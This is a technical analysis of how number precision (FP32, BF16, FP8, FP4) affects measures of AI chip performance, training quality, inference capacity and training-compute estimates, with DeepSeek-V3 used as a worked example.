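Totals for whole companies or countries are often given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. In 2024, Epoch AI based this unit on 16-bit matrix operations. Its *AI Chip Sales* now uses dense 8-bit floating-point or integer operations, because Epoch AI understands that 8-bit formats are widely used for running models and for training at major AI companies. According to Epoch AI, the choice rarely matters because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

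The table tests this on five chips, using the makers' dense speeds.

| Chip | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | TPP relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | no 8-bit matrix speed | 0.13 |
| Google TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The claim holds for the A100, the TPU v7 and the GB300. It fails for the TPU v4, which is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, and it can't apply to the V100, whose matrix units accept only FP16. On paper, the A100 has the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed as the H100, but its 8-bit speed is for integers, so it can't run FP8 training. For the B300, the type of 8-bit number matters far more than the number of bits. The chip counts as 2.3 H100s in FP8 but only 0.16 in 8-bit integers.

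Chips like the TPU v4 can affect growth rates because they are old. Replacing one of Google's TPU v4s with a TPU v7 would raise computing power about 8-fold in 16-bit H100-equivalents and 17-fold in 8-bit ones. A fleet being upgraded this way would seem to grow faster at 8 bits until the last TPU v4 was gone.

The choice of precision has little effect on the world total. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *ai chip production*, and its chips since the A100 have run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly because companies bought more chips. At that pace, an error of a factor of two across the whole stock would shift the date at which the world reached a given capacity by only seven months.

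### AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems from 2019 to early 2025. It uses 16-bit FLOP/s for its trends, adding up the dense peak speeds of the chips in each system. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. About half of this growth came from more chips and half from faster ones.

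They considered using each system's highest speed in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training during the period their data cover and began to move to 8-bit. They decided against it because it would have credited systems from the early 2020s with 8-bit speed that hardly anyone used for training, and because a forecast would have assumed that formats keep getting shorter. But they did use the highest speed to decide which systems to include, with a cut-off at 1% of the leading system's speed. Of the included systems, 92% support 16-bit arithmetic and so appear in the main trend.

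The choice of precision can change a comparison of two systems a good deal. Summit, the leader in 2019, had 27,648 V100s, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Colossus was 57 times as fast at 16 bits but only 30 times as fast in vector FP32. It was 114 times as fast when each system was measured in its shortest matrix format (16 bits for Summit, 8 for Colossus).

Pilz and colleagues found that the trends were mostly consistent across precisions. This is true of total performance, but less true of its parts. The table gives annual growth factors for the leading systems.

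| | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed (from July 2021) | Highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| Number of chips | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.51 |

When performance is measured by the highest speed, more of the growth comes from better chips and less from buying more of them. Performance per dollar grows 51% a year instead of 36%, which over ten years would be 62-fold growth instead of 22-fold. Part of this difference arises because the trends are fitted to systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up, and that ranking depends on the number format. Among systems that companies own, even total performance grows faster by this measure, 3.0-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

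The 16-bit and 8-bit columns agree much better, because most chips that support 8-bit arithmetic run it at twice their 16-bit speed. Only the "highest" series includes the switch between 16-bit and 8-bit.

### Measured training speed

Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports how fast its GB200 chips trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in several number formats. The speeds are per chip and include only the operations the model needs. NVFP4 is Nvidia's version of FP4.

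| Format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Measured speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Peak relative to BF16 | Measured relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,500 | 1,165 | 47% | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 1,547 | 31% | 2 | 1.33 |
| NVFP4 | 10,000 | 1,850 | 19% | 4 | 1.59 |

A fourfold rise in peak speed made training only 59% faster. The explanation is that faster matrix units shorten only part of the work. The chip still has to move data, exchange results with other chips and do the steps between matrix multiplications, and Nvidia also kept some of the model's layers in BF16. If a fraction *f* of the BF16 training time speeds up by a factor *k* and the rest doesn't change, the whole run speeds up by

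1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

With *f* = 0.49, this formula gives 1.32 for FP8 and 1.58 for NVFP4, almost exactly what Nvidia measured. The close match is partly luck, because in the NVFP4 run Nvidia kept more layers in BF16, which slows training, and used the memory it saved to process twice as many examples at a time, which speeds it up. If about half the time is really fixed, no format could make this training run more than about twice as fast as BF16.

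The GB300's peak FP4 speed is 50% higher than the GB200's, which raises its TPP by 50%. The formula suggests that a training run with the same fixed half would gain only about 7% in speed. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication and would probably gain more.

Peak figures therefore overstate growth when a series moves to shorter formats. On this chip, the specification sheet shows two doublings in speed from BF16 to FP4, but the gain in practice was 59%, or about two thirds of a doubling. A series that stays in BF16 avoids this error, but it omits the 59% that developers could gain if the resulting model is equally good.

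### Test results over time

The best-known speed tests for AI hardware are the MLPerf benchmarks, which the industry group MLCommons runs. In the training tests, companies measure how long their systems take to train a model to a set quality. They can choose their own number format, so a shorter format improves the result only by as much as it cuts the time needed to reach that quality.

MLPerf is an imperfect source for hardware trends because software also changes between rounds. In the November 2026 round, AMD's systems ran about 20% faster on unchanged hardware, and Nvidia's ran 20% to 85% faster depending on the test, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The 85% gain is larger than what Nvidia gained by going from BF16 to NVFP4. The article attributes the speedups to software tuning, some of it by AI coding agents. A trend through the first result for each new chip would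 mix years of software progress with hardware progress and understate what the older chips can do now.

Comparisons within a round are also difficult because systems vary widely in size and few ran every test. Nvidia entered a system with 10,240 GB300s and Google one with 8,192 TPU v7s, while AMD's largest had 128 chips. Hardwareluxx found only one clean three-way comparison, in which each company fine-tuned an older Llama model on eight chips. In that test, AMD's MI355X was about 20% faster than its MI350X, although AMD specifies only a 9% difference in 16-bit matrix speed.

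Software progress also makes claims about rival chips hard to judge. AMD announced that its MI455X, measured in October 2026, ran the DeepSeek-R1 model up to 30% faster than Nvidia's published result for its new Vera Rubin system. Software tuning alone can produce a lead of that size, and PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* points out that the Nvidia result was older and that nobody had tested the two under the same conditions.

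MLPerf can't show whether 16-bit speed grows faster than 32-bit speed, because companies submit results only in their best format. It is more useful as a check on peak figures. If a chip's peak speed doubles but its MLPerf result with mature software rises by 50%, forecasters should trust the MLPerf result more.

### Memory bandwidth and inference

The speed of inference, or running a trained model, often depends more on memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) than on arithmetic. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does one multiply-add with each weight for each request it is serving. A multiply-add counts as two operations and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte for each request. The H100 has to do about 295 operations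 per byte to keep its matrix units busy, so it would have to serve about 295 requests at once. With fewer requests, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Take a model with 8 billion weights that serves a single request on an H100, which reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second:

| Format of the weights | Size of the model (billion bytes) | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 105 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 209 |
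| FP8 | 8 | 419 |

When memory bandwidth is the limit, FP16 is exactly twice as fast as FP32 on every chip, with or without matrix units. Speeds in both formats therefore grow at the same rate as memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI hardware found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for FP32 speed. Bandwidth has grown faster lately on Nvidia's data-centre chips, from 4.8 trillion bytes per second on the H200 to 8 trillion on the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. From the V100 to the B300, bandwidth rose seven- to ninefold, depending on the version of the V100, while matrix FP16 speed rose 20-fold and vector FP32 speed rose fivefold. For inference that depends on memory, the FP32 trend would have been a better guide than the FP16 trend, though only by coincidence.

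The H200, which is an H100 with more memory, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. But its memory bandwidth is about 40% higher, and Nvidia reports that it can run some language models up to twice as fast, according to IFP. That improvement doesn't show up in FLOP/s at any precision.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference, based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model is working as an agent. Each request comes with about 262,000 tokens of earlier text and adds about 1,000 new tokens. The chip keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in memory, where they take up a lot of space, and has to read them separately for each request.

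Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The 90% range for the 4.6 is 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT. Blackwell chips provided 73% of the inference capacity but 50% of the peak 8-bit speed, so they provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak speed as all other chips combined.

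The GB300 has 2.5 times the H200's peak 8-bit speed and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth, but in Li's model it has eight times the inference capacity. The rest must come from features that neither figure measures, such as larger memory, 4-bit formats and fast links that let 72 chips work as a single system. Basing the series on 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit wouldn't have closed the gap, because the two have grown at nearly the same rate on recent chips.

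Such multiples depend heavily on the task. Nvidia reports that its GB300 systems can serve up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. The GB300's peak performance per watt is only about 1.5 times the H200's when both use FP8, or 4.6 times when the GB300 uses FP4 and the H200 uses FP8. IFP broke down a similar claim, that the GB200 is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. It attributed a factor of 2 to the use of FP4, 3.5 to a test that favoured large groups of linked chips, and 2.5 to the GB200's higher price, which left the GB200 1.7 times as fast per dollar.

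Li's index is also a model of what the hardware could do. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed. The 4.6-fold growth is still right if every chip falls short by half, but it is too high if newer chips fall further short because their software is less mature. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow because Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, raises modelled inference capacity only 2.2-fold over the GB300.

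## Training experiments: whether a low-precision operation does the same work

On a specification sheet, multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does. If the shorter format produces a worse model, or needs more operations to produce an equally good one, part of its extra speed is an artefact of counting rather than real progress. Experiments show that 16-bit operations train models as well as 32-bit ones do, and that 8-bit operations come close. Models trained with 4-bit operations are only slightly worse, but making up the difference could take a lot of computing power, and researchers disagree about whether the amount needed grows with scale.

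Most of these experiments train the same model twice on the same data and compare the final loss, which measures the model's prediction errors. A gap of 1% means the low-precision model's loss is 1% higher.

### Sixteen bits

Developers don't train models entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. They use mixed-precision training, a method that Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described for FP16. Each training step has four parts:

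1. The program keeps a master copy of the model's weights in FP32 and rounds it to FP16.
2. The chip runs the model on some examples, multiplying FP16 numbers and adding up the products in FP32.
3. The program multiplies the loss by a constant, such as 8 or 128, and calculates the gradients from it in FP16.
4. It divides the gradients by the same constant and uses them to update the FP32 master copy.

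Mixed-precision training keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 because each update changes a weight very little. FP16 turns any number smaller in magnitude than about 0.00000006 into zero, and about 5% of the gradients in a Mandarin speech model were smaller than that. Even an update that FP16 can represent disappears when the program adds it to an FP16 weight more than 2,048 times as large. When Narang and colleagues updated FP16 weights directly, the speech model's accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms.

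Loss scaling multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a constant, which lifts small gradients into FP16's range. Without it, training of the object detector Multibox SSD broke down (diverged). A factor of 8 was enough to fix this. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), current software adjusts the factor automatically, raising it after a number of steps without an overflow and lowering it as soon as one occurs.

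The table gives some of the comparisons between FP32 and mixed precision. Each pair of runs used the same training settings.

| Model | Measure | FP32 | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classification accuracy | 56.77% | 56.93% |
| ResNet-50 | Image classification accuracy | 75.92% | 76.04% |
| Multibox SSD | Object detection precision | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, English | Character error rate (lower is better) | 2.20 | 1.99 |
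| DeepSpeech 2, Mandarin | Character error rate (lower is better) | 15.82 | 15.01 |

Mixed precision did slightly better in every row. For the image models, this could easily be chance, since three FP32 runs of a translation model also differed noticeably. Narang and colleagues suggested that rounding may have helped the speech models by reducing overfitting to their training data. The largest model had only 215 million parameters (adjustable weights), but mixed precision later became standard for far larger ones.

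The result depends on the parts of training kept in 32 bits. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) found that standard training with everything in 16 bits, including the weights, didn't match the accuracy of 32-bit training. This doesn't undermine the FP16 figures on specification sheets, because matrix units can add up FP16 products in FP32. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of most of the other 32-bit steps, so their precision has little effect on how fast the arithmetic needs to be.

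BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explain that BF16's range is as wide as FP32's, so small gradients don't turn into zeros. The change mainly saved developers trouble, not computing power. FP16 also trains models well with loss scaling, which can usually be turned on with a single setting.

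### Eight bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested FP8 before using it to train its V3 model. It trained two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. In both cases the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and a follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

DeepSeek had to work around the hardware to get this result. The FP8 matrix units on Nvidia's Hopper chips keep their running totals to only about 14 bits, so DeepSeek's software moved the totals to FP32 after every four matrix instructions. It also gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale factor. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites the need for such custom software as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods weren't stable enough to save money. The extra steps take time, so the H100's peak FP8 speed is for a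 slightly faster and less accurate operation than the one DeepSeek tested.

Other 8-bit runs have failed. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) studied formats in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, including an 8-bit one called MXFP8. In some runs, mainly those with larger models and longer training, the loss rose suddenly and never recovered, while BF16 training stayed stable. The loss gap between two successful runs doesn't reflect this risk, though a failed run can waste far more computing power than a gap of 0.25%.

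### Four bits

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes, so its accuracy depends heavily on the scale factors. In Nvidia's NVFP4, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit floating-point factor, and the whole matrix has another factor in FP32. The rival format MXFP4 has one factor for every 32 numbers, and the factor must be a power of two.

For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of the run and widened to just over 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspected that noise in the tests played a part.

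The method needs several safeguards:

- About 16% of the linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, stay in BF16. When Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged.
- The program rounds gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the average come out right. It rounds 2.25 to 2 three quarters of the time and to 3 otherwise.
- A mathematical transformation spreads unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding.
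- The weights have one scale factor per 16-by-16 block, so that they round to the same values in both directions of the calculation.

In a second test, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. The final loss was 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with one trillion, so each MXFP4 operation did about 74% as much work as an NVFP4 operation, even though the two formats have the same number of bits and the same peak speed.

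Research groups have since narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of earlier methods. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) improved how training handles unusually large values, and *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended 4-bit arithmetic to the attention layers and the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tested a different 4-bit format on Huawei's chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared several methods on one model. Nvidia also used NVFP4 for a full-scale model, which it describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

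| Source | Format | Parameters (billion) | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | FP8 | 16 and 230 | about 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.25% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 8 | 1 trillion | BF16 | 1.5% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | NVFP4 | 1.3 | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% |
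| *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* | HiFloat4 | 8 and 30 | 50 billion | BF16 | under 1% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | FP4 | 3 | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | NVFP4 and MXFP4 | 8 | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 2.88% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 30 | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
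| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 | 20 trillion | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% on average |

The short runs are weak evidence. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. When they used their own method with FP4 in every layer, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, but it trained stably to a trillion tokens when they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16.

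The Ultra figure isn't fully comparable with the others, because its BF16 baselines were copies of the 550-billion-parameter model that had already been partly trained in NVFP4. Nvidia made the copies at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The comparison would therefore miss any damage from NVFP4 that those 74 billion tokens couldn't repair. Training diverged in both formats after Nvidia made the third copy, which suggests that low precision wasn't the cause.

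*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a subtler effect in an earlier Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of training, the gradients for 7% of the parameters were exactly zero. In a smaller test, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens. The number returned to normal when Nvidia switched the test model back to BF16. Zero gradients leave part of a model without a signal to learn from, but Nvidia didn't measure how much this affected the final model.

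### Scaling laws for precision

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added precision to one. They proposed that a model with *N* parameters, trained at *P* bits, performs like a smaller model with

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant that they estimated from experiments. The formula has a cube because low precision affects three parts of the model: the weights, the intermediate results (activations) and the stored values in the attention layers. Each part has its own γ in the detailed version. The predicted loss is then

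*L* = *A* × *N*_eff^(−α) + *B* × *D*^(−β) + *E*,

where *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants.

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models at 3 to 16 bits and checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. The table uses their fitted constants, including small offsets that the simplified formula omits, for a model with one billion parameters. The effective size is the product of the shares for the three parts.

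| Bits | Weights | Activations | Attention | Effective parameters (million) | Effective parameters for the cost of a billion at 16 bits (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 990 | 990 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 830 | 1,660 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 190 | 760 |

The last column uses Kumar and colleagues' assumption that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its number of bits. Eight bits is the best of the three because it halves the compute and loses only 17% of the parameters. Four bits quarters the compute but loses 81% of the parameters. Across all bit widths, Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits for any compute budget. But if a developer fixes the model's size in advance, the best precision rises slowly with the budget.

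Their 4-bit result looks far too pessimistic today. They estimated the constants from integer formats in which an entire matrix, row or column shared one scale factor. They also rounded only the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and left the gradient calculations in high precision. Floating-point runs followed their predictions closely down to about 4 bits, where integer and floating-point formats began to differ. *QuEST* (2025) kept the idea of effective parameters but used a better rounding method, and found that the best precision was around 4 bits.

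*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula's predictions have large errors at low precision. In that study, adding training data eventually made low-precision models worse, but larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raised the amount of data they could use before this happened.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of the damage from low precision remains however large the model or its dataset. They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is ¼, in a format that has only whole numbers. The program keeps a precise master copy of the weight, but the model uses the rounded value, which is either 0 or 1. When the rounded value is 0, the gradient pushes the master copy up until it rounds to 1, and then the gradient pushes it back down. The rounded weight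 repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and its average error stays higher than if it were always 0.

Their formula therefore adds a constant penalty to the loss. From 375 training runs, they estimated that NVFP4 leaves 92% of a model's parameters effective, compared with 99% for MXFP8, and that NVFP4's constant penalty is about nine times as large as MXFP8's. NVFP4's speed outweighs the penalty when the compute budget is small, but MXFP8 is better when the budget is large enough. If matrix calculations run 3 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, and 1.8 times as fast in MXFP8, then under the formula it becomes best to switch entirely to MXFP8 at around 5 × 10²² FLOP. Their largest model had 0.9 billion parameters, so that threshold is a long extrapolation.

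*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fitted trends to models with 10 million to 324 million parameters and found that the penalty for using FP4 instead of BF16 shrank as computing power grew, but did not disappear. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simple training method, concludes that low precision need not set a minimum error if the model and the training time grow together. It also finds that rounding can change how quickly the error falls as computing power grows. If that holds for real models, the value of a low-precision operation depends on the size of the training run.

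### A quality-adjusted FLOP

One way to compare precisions is to calculate how many BF16 operations would do the same job as a given number of FP8 or FP4 operations. The table does this using the constants from Kim and colleagues. For each model, it divides the number of tokens BF16 training would need to reach the low-precision loss by the number used in low-precision training. A value of 0.8 means a low-precision operation does 80% as much for training as a BF16 operation.

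| Parameters | Tokens | NVFP4 loss gap | Value of an MXFP8 operation | Value of an NVFP4 operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 million | 12.8 billion | 1.1% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 910 million | 30 billion | 1.0% | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion (extrapolated) | 1 trillion | 1.0% | 0.86 | 0.38 |

The NVFP4 gap is about 1% in every row, but it corresponds to much more computation in the last one. Loss falls more slowly as training runs grow, so a 1% improvement takes more operations. BF16 training could stop 17% earlier and still match NVFP4 for the smallest model, and 62% earlier for the 8-billion-parameter model.

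The last row is uncertain because it depends on the constant penalty. If the gap at that scale were 0.4%, as in Nvidia's test of its Ultra model, an NVFP4 operation would be worth 0.63 of a BF16 operation. Multiplied by the 1.59-fold speedup that Nvidia measured in training, that gives 1.0, so NVFP4 would have no advantage over BF16. NVFP4 would be 40% worse if each operation were worth 0.38 of a BF16 operation, and roughly 25% to 30% better with the small models' values.

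For trends in hardware performance, FP32, FP16 and BF16 operations in matrix multiplication can be counted equally, provided that the running totals stay in FP32. The large jump in speed when AI training moved to 16-bit matrix units was therefore real progress, although it happened only once. Counting FP8 operations at full value overstates progress a little. At the lowest FP8 value in the table, 0.86, the error is about a fifth of a doubling, while moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles peak speed.

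An FP4 operation isn't worth a fixed fraction of a higher-precision operation. The fraction depends on the scale factors, on which layers stay in BF16 and perhaps on the size of the training run. A constant percentage discount would lower an FP4 series without changing its growth rate. If Kim and colleagues are right that the penalty persists, the discount grows as training runs get larger, and raw FP4 speeds overstate the growth rate as well as the level.

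## Records of training runs: precision used and compute estimated

The papers and code behind AI models often record which number format the developers used for training. These records show how long a new format takes to spread. They also affect estimates of the number of operations in a training run, because one common method multiplies chip time by peak speed. An analyst who uses the FP32 peak for a BF16 run gets a result about 15 times too low.

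### How quickly developers adopt a new format

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A script searched each model's technical report and code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision" and extracted 3,000 characters on either side of each match. The language model GPT-4.1 then labeled each model's numeric format from these extracts, giving technical reports priority over code, which developers may have changed after training. Epoch AI counts mixed-precision training as 16-bit because most of its operations use 16 bits.

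The script found a format for 272 of the 837 models. Epoch AI compared the script's labels with 194 assigned by hand and found that 8 were wrong, or about 4%. Most of the errors occurred where the script inferred the format from indirect clues, such as the chips available at the time. A larger set of more than 1,500 models, 570 of them with a known format, gave very similar trends.

FP16 and BF16 spread at about the same pace. Each gained some early users in its first two years, was used in half of models around year three, and became the default within five years. If FP8 spreads at the same pace, it could be the standard by around 2028. Epoch AI thinks 4-bit training may follow, though it sees stability as an obstacle.

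Two past cycles are weak evidence for a projection, especially since both were for 16-bit formats that train models as well as FP32 does. FP8 needs more care with scale factors and running totals. It also seems to have started slowly. The H100 has supported FP8 since 2022, and a five-year cycle ending in 2028 would have to begin in 2023. But according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, no large open-source model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI still described FP8 training as emerging in May 2025.

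A bigger problem is that the survey lacks the precision used for two thirds of the models. If half of the identified models in some year used BF16, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The gaps are probably not random. Epoch AI notes that early adopters were often around or above the 90th percentile of compute for their year, and that many high-profile developers now publish few training details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The survey therefore probably misses many early adopters and dates adoption too late. It also gives every model equal weight, although a few very large runs account for much of the world's training compute.

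Some developers have already moved from FP8 to 4-bit formats. Nvidia tested NVFP4 on a 12-billion-parameter model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, then trained the much larger Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra mostly in the same format. Nvidia sells the chips that make FP4 fast, so it had more reason than most developers to try the format early. DeepSeek's V4 model stores the weights of its expert layers in FP4, but it uses quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the finished model loses less accuracy from being stored in FP4. That method doesn't require 4-bit arithmetic, so an analyst shouldn't assume the FP4 peak speed when estimating V4's training compute.

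The label "FP8" is also ambiguous. It usually covers only the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, according to *the state of fp8 training* (2025), a set of notes on the research. DeepSeek-V3 used FP8 for the three multiplications that each linear layer needs, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Its attention calculations, normalisation and output layer stayed in BF16 or FP32, as did the master weights and the optimiser's data.

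### Two ways to estimate a run's compute

The first method counts operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token, which is two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the program needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. This gives the usual approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

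If the model sees the same data more than once, each pass counts. Nothing in the formula depends on precision.

The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Training compute can be estimated from the hardware used and the training time, even when a model's design is secret or complicated. But the estimate relies on the hardware's peak speed, which depends on the number format, and on utilisation, which is calculated as a fraction of that peak.

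DeepSeek published enough about V3 for both methods. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only some of its parameters, 37 billion out of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the result 18 times too high, a larger error than using the FP32 peak would cause.

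Pretraining took about 2.66 million chip hours, or 9.6 billion chip seconds, on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100. The H800 has slower links between chips and lower FP64 speed, but the same speed in the formats that matter here. The table shows the second method's compute estimate for each possible peak speed.

| Peak speed used | Trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation that would match the count | Estimate at 35% utilisation (FLOP) |
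|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 67 | 511% | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| TF32, matrix | 495 | 69% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| BF16, matrix | 989 | 35% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, matrix | 1,979 | 17% | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

A utilisation rate of 35% is normal for BF16 training. Combining it with the FP32 peak makes the compute estimate about 15 times too low, because the BF16 peak is about 15 times higher. An analyst who can also count operations would notice the error, since the implied utilisation would be an impossible 511%. Confusing the BF16 and FP8 peaks causes a factor-of-two error, which is harder to spot because 35% and 17% are both believable utilisation rates.

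A commenter made that smaller error in *Artemium's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. The commenter estimated V3's compute from 2.8 million chip hours, an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, and got about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice what counting gives. The official FP8 peak is well above the commenter's figure and would have raised the estimate to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

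### Utilisation depends on the format

DeepSeek itself reports a utilisation of 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on how it counts attention. It calculated both percentages from the BF16 peak, although it trained the model in FP8. Each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second, so the operations per token determine the rest:

| Operations counted | Billion FLOP per token | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
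|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 | 35% | 17% |
| The same plus the attention the model needs | 250 | 39% | 19% |
| The same with the full attention matrix | 280 | 44% | 22% |

The last two rows differ because a language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it needs just half the attention matrix. All six percentages describe the same run at the same speed, yet the highest is 2.5 times the lowest. Anyone who reuses a published utilisation rate therefore has to know which operations it counts and which peak it assumes.

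About 12% of the operations V3 needs are attention operations that stayed in higher precision, so neither the BF16 peak nor the FP8 peak is quite right for it. A chip that did 12% of its operations at the BF16 peak and the rest at the FP8 peak would average about 1,760 trillion FLOP/s. Relative to that average, utilisation was 22%.

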